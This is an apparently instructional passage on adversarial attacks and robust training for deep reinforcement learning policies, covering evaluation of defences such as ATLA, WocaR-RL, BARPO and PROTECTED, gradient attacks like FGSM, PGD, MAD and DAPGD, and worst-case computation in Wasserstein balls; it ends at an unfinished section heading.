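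On the Atari game BankHeist, with a perturbation budget of 3/255, SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR-RL earned rewards of 1,176, 1,176 and 1,214 under a ten-step gradient attack. They earned 489, 508 and 754 under PA-AD, an attacker that learns which way to push the policy's action and then uses a gradient to find an observation that does so. WocaR-RL's worst-case critic would have appeared to add almost no robustness if the policies had been tested only with the gradient attack.

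**ATLA** (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains the agent against a learned adversary. In the primary paper, Zhang and colleagues freeze the agent and update a neural-network adversary that receives reward −r whenever the agent receives r. They then freeze the adversary, update the agent on the adversary's false observations, and repeat both steps. For a fixed adversary, the agent's task is a partially observable MDP, so memory can help. The agent's advantage estimates must also use the false observations, because using the true states made the results worse.

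*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) warns that an ATLA agent may learn to resist only the kind of attacker it trained against. That paper's variant, PA-ATLA, trains against PA-AD instead. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) later tested both agents on Ant. Under the attacker from ATLA's own training, ATLA scored 3,765 and PA-ATLA scored 3,694, but under PA-AD, ATLA fell to 220 while PA-ATLA kept 2,986.

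### Matched training conditions

Equal training can mean equal steps for the agent or equal simulated steps in total. These differ for ATLA, which gives agent and adversary turns of equal length, so half of its steps train an adversary that is never deployed. A tester who gives ATLA's agent as many steps as ordinary PPO runs twice as much simulation for ATLA, while one who matches the total gives ATLA's agent half as many steps. Liang and colleagues trained WocaR-RL for half as many steps as RADIAL and the ATLA methods on three MuJoCo tasks, and for 75 per cent as many as the other methods on Ant. This supports their claim of efficiency, but a comparison of final returns also needs runs of equal length, which they report separately.

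Tuning can also make the comparison unfair. Zhang and colleagues trained SA-PPO with PPO settings that others had already optimised for the undefended agent, changing only κ, which they chose from six values. This gave the defence a modest advantage. Tuning a method with three or four extra parameters involves trying many more settings, and a fair tester would allow the comparison policies a similar search.

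Numbers copied from another paper are a poor substitute for retraining. For WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah with a budget of 0.15, Liu and colleagues report a nominal return of 6,032 and a return of 4,269 under PA-AD, while Li and colleagues report 4,723 and 2,498. The second pair comes from the median of 17 agents, trained with the official code under the same settings as the methods it was compared with. Training is random for both the victim policy and the attacker, so gaps of this size can appear without any error. Labels can also mislead, as in the table of Liu and colleagues, where the "ATLA-PPO" row repeats the 2021 paper's figures for the LSTM version with SA-PPO's penalty, not those for plain ATLA.

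There is also no single leading method to compare with. Li and colleagues tested SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR-RL under six attacks. Judged by each method's worst result across those attacks, SA-PPO was the best of the three on Hopper, WocaR-RL on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and RADIAL on Ant, where it beat SA-PPO by only 9 points. A new defence that beats only one of these methods may have been tested on that method's weakest task.

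### Why robust training costs nominal return

Li and colleagues also compared standard policy optimisation, which maximises the return without an adversary, with adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO), which maximises the return under the strongest adversary. They built both on PPO and tested them on four MuJoCo tasks under six attacks: random noise, a critic-guided attack, an attack on the action, Robust Sarsa and two trained attackers. Each cell below gives the nominal return, then the lowest return under attack.

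| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| ARPO plus the standard objective | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

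ARPO resists attacks far better than standard PPO but loses between 32 and 72 per cent of the nominal return. Li and colleagues argue that good robust policies exist but training fails to find them. As in the 2025 work on infinity measurement error, false observations may not change the best action, in which case the standard and robust objectives have the same best policy. But gradient methods stop at any first-order stationary policy, roughly one that no small change to the parameters improves.

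Under the strongest adversary, robust policies keep most of their return, while fragile ones lose much of theirs. The policies between two robust ones can then have lower returns than either, so a search that starts near the worse robust policy can't pass through them to reach the better one. Li and colleagues call such local optima "sticky". In a problem with two states and two actions, searches from about a third of the starting policies ended at one.

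The proposed remedy, BARPO, replaces the strongest adversary with one that maximises the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions at the true and false observations. It also mixes in the standard objective. The change of adversary alone raised ARPO's nominal return by 75 to 156 per cent and its lowest attacked return by 4 to 209 per cent. Since both rose together, robustness and nominal return do not simply trade off against each other.

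So most of the loss in ARPO was avoidable, but it is unclear whether all of it was. The valleys are well documented in the small problem, but the evidence for them in MuJoCo is indirect, and the assumption of a shared best policy is doubtful when actions are continuous torques. BARPO still loses 44 per cent of its return on Ant and 64 per cent on Hopper.

A tester shouldn't rank policies by percentage loss, because a policy that does nothing would lose nothing. In the table, ARPO loses less than 4 per cent on Ant, which makes it look far more robust than BARPO, but BARPO earns more under all six attacks.

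### Weak and absent attacks

Liu and colleagues object to preparing an agent only for the worst case. A real attacker may manage only occasional or mild interference if the sensors are well protected. Even an attacker with full access may fail to find the strongest attack, since training one is difficult. An agent that accepts a lower nominal return to guard against the strongest attack therefore performs worse in ordinary use, in exchange for protection it seldom needs.

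Their method, PROTECTED, trains a small set of policies and chooses among them between episodes. Each new policy joins the set because, against some attacker, it earns much more than the policies already there. During deployment, a bandit algorithm, which learns from rewards which option to pick, shifts probability towards the policies that have been doing well. The measure of success is regret. If the agent uses policy π_t in episode t and the attacker uses ν_t, then

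regret after T episodes = max over π of Σₜ [J(π, ν_t) − J(π_t, ν_t)].

Low regret means that the agent did almost as well as the best single policy chosen with hindsight, whether the attacks were strong, weak or absent. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can efficiently guarantee low regret against every attacker when the agent is compared with all possible policies. When it is compared only with a finite set of K policies, its average regret per episode is at most 2H√(K log K / T), where H is the highest possible return and T is the number of episodes. For five policies and 800 episodes, the bound is about 20 per cent of H. A policy outside the set may do better than the best one in it, and the bound does not cover that difference.

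On Ant, PROTECTED with five policies had a return of 5,769 without an attack and 4,312 under PA-AD, compared with 5,596 and 3,164 for WocaR-RL. On Walker2d, PROTECTED had returns of 6,319 and 5,803, compared with 4,156 and 2,722 for WocaR-RL. WocaR-RL did better in one case, on HalfCheetah under the trained attacker from the 2021 paper. PROTECTED also led on Ant when PA-AD switched on and off during the test. PROTECTED took about twice as long to train as WocaR-RL or PA-ATLA.

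Worst-case testing can be defended against part of this criticism, because a worst-case return is a lower bound on the return against every weaker adversary in the same set. The tester also needn't guess how often attacks will come, whereas an average over weak attacks depends on that guess. Regret also allows the agent to do badly while it learns, and in these tests it needed up to 800 episodes to identify its best policy. That may be acceptable for a video game but not for a car that can crash in the first episode. An attacker who knows that the agent adapts can plan for it, so the tester must attack the whole selection procedure rather than one frozen policy.

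These points don't justify choosing a policy with a poor nominal return when another has the same worst-case return and does better the rest of the time. Testers should therefore report returns without an attack, under the worst-case attack, and under some attacks in between. To isolate the benefit of PROTECTED's training, they could also give the same bandit five WocaR-RL policies from separate training runs, because part of the gain may come from having five policies to choose from.

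### Comparison policies for Wasserstein robustness

An agent trained against a Wasserstein ball around the next-state distribution can be compared with three other policies. The first is an undefended policy with the same algorithm and network, trained only in the reference simulator for the same total number of simulated steps, including any that the adversary used. The second is trained with randomly varied dynamics (domain randomisation). Like the comparison with noise training for observations, this one tests whether choosing the worst dynamics helps more than varying them at random. The third could train against next-state shifts inside the norm ball of the same radius. If it does as well as the Wasserstein agent when rare, large shifts occur, training on the larger Wasserstein ball has brought no visible benefit.

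A robust method used for comparison should also prepare the agent for changed dynamics. One candidate is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which an opponent acts directly on the environment during training. RARL aims to make the agent robust to changes in quantities such as mass, length and friction, as Zhang and colleagues explain.

SA-PPO and WocaR-RL train for errors in observations, so they are not enough as baselines for a Wasserstein agent trained for changes in dynamics. SA-Reg is exactly zero for a policy that always takes the same action, such as the car that ignores its reported position, even if that action fails when the dynamics change. Beating SA-PPO on a robot with a heavier leg would show only that the Wasserstein agent outperforms a policy that never trained for heavier legs, which a simpler method of training for changed dynamics might also do. An observation-robust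 policy is still worth adding as an extra row, to show whether smoother actions happen to help when the dynamics change. It is a direct competitor only if the Wasserstein ball is around the observations. Even then, it was trained only for small errors, so the tester should also add a policy trained with occasional large sensor faults.

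## Gradient attacks on observations

A tester who has the victim policy's network can use gradients to search the perturbation set for harmful observations. The attack keeps the network's weights fixed, computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the observation rather than the weights, as training would, and changes the observation. The aim is to lower the return, but the return also depends on the simulator and on every later step, so the tester can't compute its gradient from the policy network alone. These attacks therefore optimise a surrogate loss that can be computed from the current observation. Much of their strength depends on which surrogate the tester picks.

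### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every coordinate of the observation by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It starts from the true state s, the policy π, a loss L and the budget ε:

1. Pass s through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to get ∇L(s), the rate at which the loss rises with each coordinate.
3. Keep only the sign of each rate and set ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇L(s)).
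4. Show ŝ to the policy in place of s.

The output is a corner of the norm ball, so it needs no projection. If the loss is linear in the observation, no other point in the ball has a higher loss. For a neural network, linearity is only an approximation.

For example, a policy with three sensor readings chooses between left and right. It picks right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 2s₁ − s₂ + 0.5s₃. At s = (0.3, 0.1, −0.2), z is 0.4 and the probability of right is 0.60. The attack increases the loss −log π(right | ŝ), where ŝ is the perturbed observation. This loss rises as right becomes less likely. Its gradient at s is −0.40 · (2, −1, 0.5) = (−0.80, 0.40, −0.20), with signs (−, +, −). Moving each reading by the full budget of 0.2 in the direction of its sign gives ŝ = (0.1, 0.3, −0.4). At ŝ, z is −0.3 and the probability of right is 0.43, so left is now more likely.

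Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) brought this method to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* and described their study as the first of its kind, though Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with showing slightly earlier that DQN was vulnerable. For an image classifier, the loss uses the correct label. A policy has no equivalent correct action, so Huang and colleagues used the policy's own preferred action, assuming that a trained policy usually chooses well. DQN chooses the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change in the input almost never alters that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To get a useful gradient, they converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, but only to compute the attack.

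They attacked agents for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and two algorithms that learn stochastic policies, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) and A3C. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies, attacked up to three of the best and averaged the return over ten episodes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation budget of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. DQN was the most vulnerable. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game did less damage, but still lowered the return significantly in most games.

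A change of 0.001 is smaller than one grey level in an 8-bit image, so it disappears if the attacked frame is converted back to that format. The result shows how sensitive the network is, but an attacker who could alter only the 8-bit image could not make this change.

Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the Euclidean change to ε√d and the total absolute change to εd, where d is the number of input coordinates. The attack with a limit on the total change hurt the agents most. In Pong, it drew a false ball below the real one. But at the same ε, the Euclidean limit allows every change that the largest-coordinate limit allows, and the total-change limit allows every change that the Euclidean limit allows. In the three-sensor example, attacks under the largest-coordinate, Euclidean and total-change limits reduce the probability of right to 0.43, 0.40 and 0.31, respectively. The ranking in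 the games partly reflects these larger sets of allowed changes, so it doesn't show that changing a few pixels a lot is more dangerous.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones. With a step size α and N iterations, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start at ŝ₀, the true state plus a little random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point ŝₖ.
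3. Move to ŝₖ + α · sign(∇L(ŝₖ)).
4. Project back into the ball by clipping coordinate i to the range from sᵢ − ε to sᵢ + ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N iterations are complete, then output the last point.

In the example, a first step of 0.15 from the true state gives (0.15, 0.25, −0.35). A second gives (0, 0.4, −0.5), which is outside the ball, so clipping returns it to (0.1, 0.3, −0.4). FGSM gives the same result because the policy is linear in z, so the signs of the gradient never change. In a neural network the signs can change from point to point, so recomputing the gradient helps. But it takes tens or hundreds of passes through the network for each observation, while FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass.

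The step size α must also be large enough. If α = ε/N, a coordinate can move from the true state to the edge of the ball only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all N iterations. A single sign change leaves it short of the edge, and a tester may then mistake a weak attack for a robust policy.

Zhang and colleagues used ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255 to reduce an undefended DQN's score from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. These are the lowest scores the games allow, so no attack could have reduced them further. The choice of loss matters when the attacked return is still well above the minimum.

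### What the attack optimises

| Surrogate loss | Attacks that use it | Gradient at the true state | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the preferred action less likely | FGSM and PGD with discrete actions | Usually not zero | Which action replaces it |
| Lower the critic's value of the chosen action, Q(s, π(ŝ)) | Critic-based attacks | Usually not zero | Later attacks, and errors in the critic |
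| Maximise the change in the action distribution | MAD, DAPGD | Zero | Whether the change is harmful |

Making the preferred action less likely reduces the agent's return only slightly if the next-best action is nearly as good. A critic-based attack avoids this problem by using the gradient of Q(s, π(ŝ)) with respect to the false observation ŝ, holding the true state s fixed. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of the action's effect on the value and the false observation's effect on the action. Pattanaik and colleagues' earlier version differentiated Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which treats the false state as the true one. Zhang and colleagues found that holding s fixed made the attack more successful. The attack still needs a critic with informative gradients, and for PPO the tester must first learn a Q-function, as Robust Sarsa does.

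The maximal action difference attack (MAD), also from Zhang and colleagues, needs no critic. It searches for the ŝ that maximises the KL divergence between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ). This divergence, which SA-PPO's penalty also uses, is never negative and equals zero when the two distributions are the same. The true state is therefore a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so FGSM with this loss would return the true state unchanged.

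Suppose the three-sensor policy outputs a torque with mean μ(s) = 2s₁ − s₂ + 0.5s₃ and variance 1. The divergence is then half the squared change in the mean, and its gradient is (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) · (2, −1, 0.5). This gradient is zero at ŝ = s, so the search needs a random start, which can determine whether the attack harms or helps the agent. If the search starts with s₁ raised by 0.01, the gradient becomes (0.04, −0.02, 0.01), and a step of 0.2 followed by clipping raises the mean torque from 0.4 to 1.1. If it starts with s₁ lowered by 0.01, the mean torque falls to −0.3. The divergence is 0.245 in both cases, so the two perturbations are equally good under MAD's objective. But if the value of torque a is −(a − 1)², the value rises from −0.36 to −0.01 in the first case and falls to −1.69 in the second.

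Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to MAD's gradient at every iteration, so the first step from the true state is pure noise and later steps can follow a real gradient. Schott and colleagues list MAD as requiring a single forward and backward pass, but a single step from the true state would be only a random attack.

MAD's strength varies widely between tasks. It hardly affected undefended PPO on Walker2d, but on Humanoid it reduced the return from 5,271 to 1,140, while the return was 5,495 under an attack that used the critic from PPO's training. MAD is also a weak test of SA-PPO, which is trained to limit the divergence that MAD maximizes. On Hopper, SA-PPO trained with noisy gradient steps had a return of 2,997 under MAD but only 1,403 under Robust Sarsa.

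### The distribution-aware attack

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, argue that many attacks on continuous policies fail because they target a single sampled action. The agent can then pick a neighbouring action that is about as good. Their distribution-aware attack, DAPGD, runs PGD on the Bhattacharyya distance between the two action distributions,

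−log ∫ √(π(a | ŝ) · π(a | s)) da,

which is zero when they coincide and grows as their overlap shrinks. Its gradient is also zero at the true state, so the search begins with a little Gaussian noise.

DAPGD was tested in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with hazards, where a race car had to reach a goal, follow a circle or press buttons. The attacks targeted TRPO policies with a budget of 0.1. DAPGD was compared with FGSM, PGD and five variants of them. DI²-FGSM randomly transforms the input, MI-FGSM adds momentum, and NI-FGSM adds momentum with a look-ahead step. TPGD maximises a KL divergence, and EOT-PGD applies random transformations at each iteration. The table gives the lowest mean return under DAPGD and the lowest under any of the other seven attacks, across all the settings tried for each. The "defended" policies had trained for a further 5 million steps under PGD.

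| Policy and task | Reference return | Best comparison attack | DAPGD | DAPGD's extra reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, Goal | 26.04 | 20.34 | 19.97 | 6.5% |
| Undefended, Circle | 42.14 | 33.75 | 33.35 | 4.8% |
| Undefended, Button | 9.15 | 6.55 | 5.38 | 44.7% |
| Defended, Goal | 24.75 | 22.35 | 21.18 | 49.1% |
| Defended, Circle | 39.86 | 38.04 | 37.94 | 5.6% |
| Defended, Button | 9.29 | 7.83 | 7.51 | 21.4% |

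The last column compares the two reductions in return. It averages 18.67 per cent for undefended policies and 25.38 per cent for defended ones, which are the margins Duan and colleagues report. Most of the undefended average comes from Button. The defended average is harder to interpret because several attacks on Circle left the defended policy with a return several standard deviations above its reference return. That reference may be a return under PGD rather than a nominal return.

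TPGD, which also compares whole distributions, was the best comparison attack on the undefended policies in every task. This supports the argument against sampling single actions but is weaker evidence for the Bhattacharyya distance in particular. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, that distance is a quarter of the KL divergence, so both have the same sign gradients and lead to the same attack, apart from the random start. The Bhattacharyya distance can have a real advantage only if the policy's covariance changes with the observation.

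The PGD baseline also looks weak. With 50 iterations, it did less damage than single-step FGSM on all three undefended policies, probably because it compares newly sampled actions at each iteration. Near the true state, the difference between two samples is mostly noise, so successive steps can cancel. The projection is also worth checking before reusing the method, because the printed algorithm adds the clipped change to the already perturbed observation, which would take the result outside the ball. This is probably a misprint for the true observation.

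### Attacks on a few coordinates

An ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker change every reading by up to ε, so leaving one reading alone does not allow larger changes to the others. A sparse attack, which changes only a few readings, makes more sense when the perturbation set limits the number of altered readings or their total change, for instance because the attacker controls only two of a robot's sensors.

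The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) suits such a limit. It computes the derivative of every output with respect to every input, changes the coordinate that most favours a chosen wrong action over the others, and repeats. Each iteration takes one backward pass per output, so Schott and colleagues describe the attack as needing a lot of computation. They also describe an attack that runs whole episodes with different groups of coordinates under attack, ranks the groups by their effect on the return, and keeps the one that lowers the return most.

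Two recent attacks learn which coordinates to emphasise. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, STAR. (Zongyuan Zhang led this work; Huan Zhang led the work on MAD.) A network sorts the coordinates into critical and redundant ones. STAR then changes each critical coordinate by βε and each redundant one by (1 − β)ε, with β between 0 and 1, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. Training determines only the sizes of the changes, because the gradient sets their directions.

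*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AGMR, which also adjusts β according to the size of the gradients. "Masked" here means that the attack selects coordinates, which is unrelated to gradient masking, where a policy's gradients are uninformative. β is the sigmoid of a number between 0 and 1, so it always lies between 0.50 and 0.73, although the paper describes it as approaching 1. AGMR therefore leaves more than a quarter of the allowance unused on every coordinate.

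Both attacks are limited to an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, and FGSM already changes every coordinate by the full ε. Shrinking the change to one coordinate therefore doesn't allow a larger change to another. If the two attacks lower the return more than FGSM does, the mask must be correcting for errors in the surrogate loss by shrinking changes that are harmless or even helpful to the agent.

The evidence is better for STAR. Its tests used two simulated four-legged robots running PPO policies, with 20 episodes per attack. On Aliengo, with a budget of 0.025, the average reward per step was 0.941 without an attack, 0.674 under the strongest comparison attack and 0.622 under STAR. On ANYmal, with a budget of 0.1, the figures were 1.141, 0.782 and 0.714. The gap between STAR and the strongest comparison attack is about two standard errors on Aliengo and four on ANYmal. However, the iterative comparison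 attacks used a step size of ε/N, so they may not have used the full budget.

The two theorems behind STAR do not support it. Both rely on the sum of the changes in all the actions' probabilities, which is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the attack. As written, the "necessary" condition holds for every attack, and the "sufficient" one holds only for attacks that leave the policy's actions unchanged.

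AGMR produced the lowest mean reward of the attacks on all three terrains tested, but each mean came from only ten episodes. On flat ground, ANYmal's mean reward was 0.623 (standard deviation 0.328) under AGMR and 0.777 (0.197) under the next-best attack. The gaps on hills and among obstacles were even smaller relative to the standard deviations, so these results don't establish that AGMR is stronger than the other attacks.

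### Timing, and the gap between one step and the return

A timed attack perturbs only the steps where the decision matters most, such as those with a large gap between the best and worst Q-values. This is useful if the perturbation set limits the number of attacked steps, or if frequent interference would expose the attacker. If the adversary may act at every step, skipping steps gives it no extra power. Schott and colleagues describe the enchanting attack, which uses a learned model to predict future states, picks an action that leads towards a bad state, and then uses a gradient to find an observation that triggers that action.

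An adversary has to plan ahead to do the most damage, because the most harmful action now may not begin the most harmful sequence. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 if it takes the road home. At a fork, an adversary can make it either pause or take a cliff path. If nobody attacks it again, the robot earns 97 after pausing and 99 on the cliff path. No later perturbation can hurt it on the road, but on the cliff path a small one makes it fall and leaves it with 10. An attack guided by a perfect critic of the ordinary policy compares 97 with 99 and makes the robot pause. The worst-case adversary sends it along the cliff path and then makes it fall.

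At each state, the worst-case adversary chooses the ŝ in B(s) that minimises

Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · E[R(s, a, s′) + γV_w(s′)],

where V_w is the value when the attacks continue in the worst possible way. The critic-based attack uses the ordinary value V instead of V_w, and so overlooks states that are safe only if the adversary leaves them alone. MAD uses neither value. Finding V_w means solving a reinforcement learning problem for the adversary, which is why some testers train an attacker.

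The effects of one-step attacks can also cancel out over time. MAD starts a new search at each time step, so it may push a torque up at one step and down at the next. If nothing corrects the pushes, 100 of size 0.7 in random directions typically add up to about 7, while 100 in the same direction add up to 70. Schott and colleagues list a variant of FGSM that carries momentum from one time step to the next, which should reduce such reversals.

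Extra PGD iterations do not close this gap, because they only improve the search for a maximum of the same surrogate objective. The BankHeist results fit this explanation. SA-DQN's reward under PA-AD, an attack that learns from whole episodes, was less than half its reward under a ten-step gradient attack.

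## Computing the worst case in a Wasserstein ball

Unlike the norm-ball attacks on observations, an attack within a Wasserstein ball has to search over probability distributions, and a distribution over a continuous state space can take infinitely many numbers to describe. Optimal transport theory gives an exact reduction to a search over one number and a shift for each sampled next state. Solving this reduced problem fast enough for training requires approximations, which are least reliable when a rare, large shift does the most harm.

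### From a distribution to one multiplier

Fix a state s and an action a. Let u(y) = R(s, a, y) + γV(y) be the reward plus discounted future value that the agent gets if the next state is y. The adversary wants the distribution P, within distance ε of the reference P₀, that gives the lowest expected value of u. The dual formula expresses this minimum as

min over P of E[u(y)] = max over λ ≥ 0 of {E[min over y of (u(y) + λ · d(s′, y)^p)] − λε^p},

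where s′ on the right comes from P₀. The multiplier λ acts as a price. Moving a sampled next state from s′ to y costs the adversary λ · d(s′, y)^p, so a move is worthwhile only if it lowers u by more than that.

Half of the formula is easy to prove. For any P in the ball, the cheapest transport plan has an average cost E[d(s′, y)^p] of at most ε^p. Therefore

E[u(y)] ≥ E[u(y) + λ · d(s′, y)^p] − λε^p.

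Replacing each y with the best choice for its s′ can only lower the right-hand side, so every λ gives a lower bound on the worst case. The best λ makes this bound exact, which is harder to prove. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) takes this result from a 2019 theorem by Blanchet and Murthy, and assumes a compact (closed and bounded) state space and a continuous u.

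λ is easy to find because the expression in braces is a concave function of one variable and the best λ is at most (E[u(s′)] − min u)/ε^p. Any larger λ gives a worse bound than λ = 0. The minimum over y is harder to find because each sampled next state needs a separate search. If a search stops at a local minimum, its result is too high and the formula may no longer give a lower bound. The result is also not the return under an actual attack. To get a valid upper bound, the tester has to carry out the attack by moving the simulator to the chosen y, staying within the budget, and measuring the return.

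The best λ also measures how sensitive the agent is to the size of the ball. Hou and colleagues use the envelope theorem to show that if ε^p grows by a small amount x, the one-step worst case falls by about λx.

### The gradient-norm approximation

For small shifts, a linear approximation of u removes the search over y. Take order 2 with Euclidean distance, and let g be the gradient of u at s′. A shift of v changes u by about g · v, so the adversary minimises

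g · v + λ‖v‖².

The minimum is at v = −g/(2λ), where the expression equals −‖g‖²/(4λ). Let G = √E[‖g‖²] be the root-mean-square gradient over the next states. The dual formula then becomes

E[u(s′)] + max over λ of {−G²/(4λ) − λε²}.

The best multiplier is λ = G/(2ε), and substituting it gives

worst case ≈ E[u(s′)] − εG.

The predicted loss is thus the radius times a norm of the value gradient. At order infinity, the average size of the gradient replaces its root mean square. The ground distance determines how to measure that size. If the distance is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, the size is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. For a single next state with gradient g = (3, −4) and radius ε = 0.1, the predicted loss is 0.5 with Euclidean distance and 0.7 with the largest-coordinate distance. With the largest-coordinate distance, the harmful shift is −ε · sign(g),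 which is the FGSM step applied to the true next state instead of the observation.

The error of the linear approximation depends on how quickly the gradient changes. Suppose the gradient is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes between any two points by at most L times the distance between them. The approximation at s′ is then wrong by at most ½L‖v‖² after a shift of v. The average of ‖v‖² is at most ε², so the true loss lies between εG − ½Lε² and εG + ½Lε². If G is 10, L is 50 and ε is 0.1, the predicted loss is 1 and the true loss is between 0.75 and 1.25.

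At order 1, this reasoning fails even for a small radius. A radius of 0.1 allows a shift of 10 units with probability 0.01, and the gradient at s′ gives no information about a point that far away.

### When gradient descent solves the inner problem

A tester who doesn't want to rely on the linear approximation can search for y by gradient descent on

h(y) = u(y) + λ‖y − s′‖².

Gradient descent reliably finds the minimum if h is strongly convex, that is, if it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. The penalty has curvature 2λ in every direction. Since the gradient of u is L-Lipschitz, u curves downwards by at most L. The total curvature is therefore at least 2λ − L, and h is strongly convex if

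2λ > L.

It then has a single minimum, and gradient descent with a small enough step converges to it from any starting point. Substituting the first-order multiplier λ = G/(2ε) turns the condition into

ε < G/L.

With G = 10 and L = 50, the radius must be less than 0.2. This limit is a rule of thumb, because the exact multiplier differs somewhat from the first-order one. Just below the limit, the error bound ½Lε² is almost half of the predicted loss εG, so the gradient-norm formula may be far off even though the search over y is still reliable.

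*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) gives the corresponding condition for supervised learning, which requires a transport cost with curvature of at least 1 and a multiplier greater than L. The cost ½‖y − s′‖² has curvature 1, so the condition is λ > L. The cost ‖y − s′‖² has curvature 2, which gives 2λ > L, as above.

Hou and colleagues cite this result but link it to a bound on the size of the gradient, which is not sufficient. For example, the slope of sin(100y)/100 never exceeds 1 in magnitude, but its curvature reaches 100, and at λ = 1 the penalised problem can have many local minima. A critic built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, in general has no finite L because its gradient jumps at the boundaries between linear pieces, so no multiplier satisfies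 the condition.

### A cliff that the gradient does not detect

Suppose the reference dynamics always lead to the same next state s′, and u is 100 everywhere within distance 1 of it and 0 beyond. This resembles a walking robot that recovers from any small push but falls after a large one. With a radius of 0.1, the results are:

| Perturbation set | Highest probability of a jump past the edge | True worst case | Gradient-norm estimate |
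|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wasserstein ball, order 2 | 0.01 | 99 | 100 |
| Wasserstein ball, order 1 | 0.1 | 90 | 100 |

The dual formula gives these values correctly if the search over y covers the whole space. The adversary can stay at s′, with no penalty and u = 100, or jump just past the edge, with a penalty of λ and u = 0. The inner minimum is therefore the smaller of 100 and λ, and at order 2 the formula maximises min(100, λ) − 0.01λ. A multiplier of 50 gives 49.5, 100 gives 99, and 200 gives 98. All three are valid lower bounds, and the one at λ = 100 is exact. At order 1 the deduction is 0.1λ and the maximum is 90.

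The gradient at s′ is zero, so the approximation predicts no loss. Gradient descent on the penalised problem does no better, even with extra iterations, because s′ is already a local minimum. A small random start doesn't help either, since u is flat up to distance 1 and the penalty pulls the search back toward s′. The error looks small at order 2, but it recurs at every step of the episode.

To find such an attack, the tester has to try distant points. States from logged episodes in which the policy failed are natural candidates. Jumping to a candidate y at distance d > ε with the highest permitted probability, (ε/d)^p, lowers the expected value by

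(ε/d)^p · [u(s′) − u(y)].

The tester can compute this for thousands of candidates, pick the one with the largest value and run that attack in the simulator. At order 2, a point at distance 2 is a better choice than a point at distance 1 only if it is more than four times as harmful.

Rare jumps give the adversary no advantage when u is convex, or bowl-shaped. Every distribution in the ball has a mean within ε of s′. By Jensen's inequality, a convex u is no higher at that mean than its average over the distribution, so shifting the state to the mean does at least as much damage. The norm ball and the Wasserstein balls of every order therefore have the same worst case. But convexity is a poor assumption for a walking robot's value function, which is typically high and fairly flat while the robot is stable and drops steeply where it begins to fall.

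### Spreading a shared budget over samples

When the reference dynamics are random, several next states share one budget. Substituting λ = G/(2ε) into the best shift from the gradient-norm derivation gives v = −εg/G, so an order-2 adversary moves each sample a distance proportional to the size of its gradient. With four equally likely next states, gradients of size 1, 1, 3 and 5, and a radius of 0.3, the root-mean-square gradient is 3. The samples therefore move by 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, for a predicted loss of 0.9. A norm-ball adversary moves every sample by 0.3, for a predicted loss of 0.75.

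A Wasserstein version of projected gradient descent extends this to functions that aren't linear:

1. Start each sample at its reference position plus a little noise.
2. Move every sample against the gradient of u, using the same step size for all and keeping the gradients' relative lengths.
3. Compute the root-mean-square distance of the samples from their reference positions.
4. If it exceeds ε, shrink all the shifts by the same factor until it equals ε.
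5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Ordinary PGD gives every sample the same perturbation limit. Researchers developed Wasserstein versions of PGD in 2025 and tested them on classification and financial hedging, not on standard control tasks.

In a rectangular ball, only the possible next states of the same state-action pair may share a budget. MuJoCo control tasks give each pair a single next state, so there are no other samples to share the budget with unless the tester makes copies of that state. With 100 copies, moving one by a distance of 1 and leaving the others in place uses a root-mean-square distance of exactly 0.1. The copies can therefore represent the jump off the cliff, but the gradient won't find it.

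If an attack shares one budget among transitions from different states, it searches the larger, averaged set, so a drop in return wouldn't refute a claim about the rectangular ball.

### Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning

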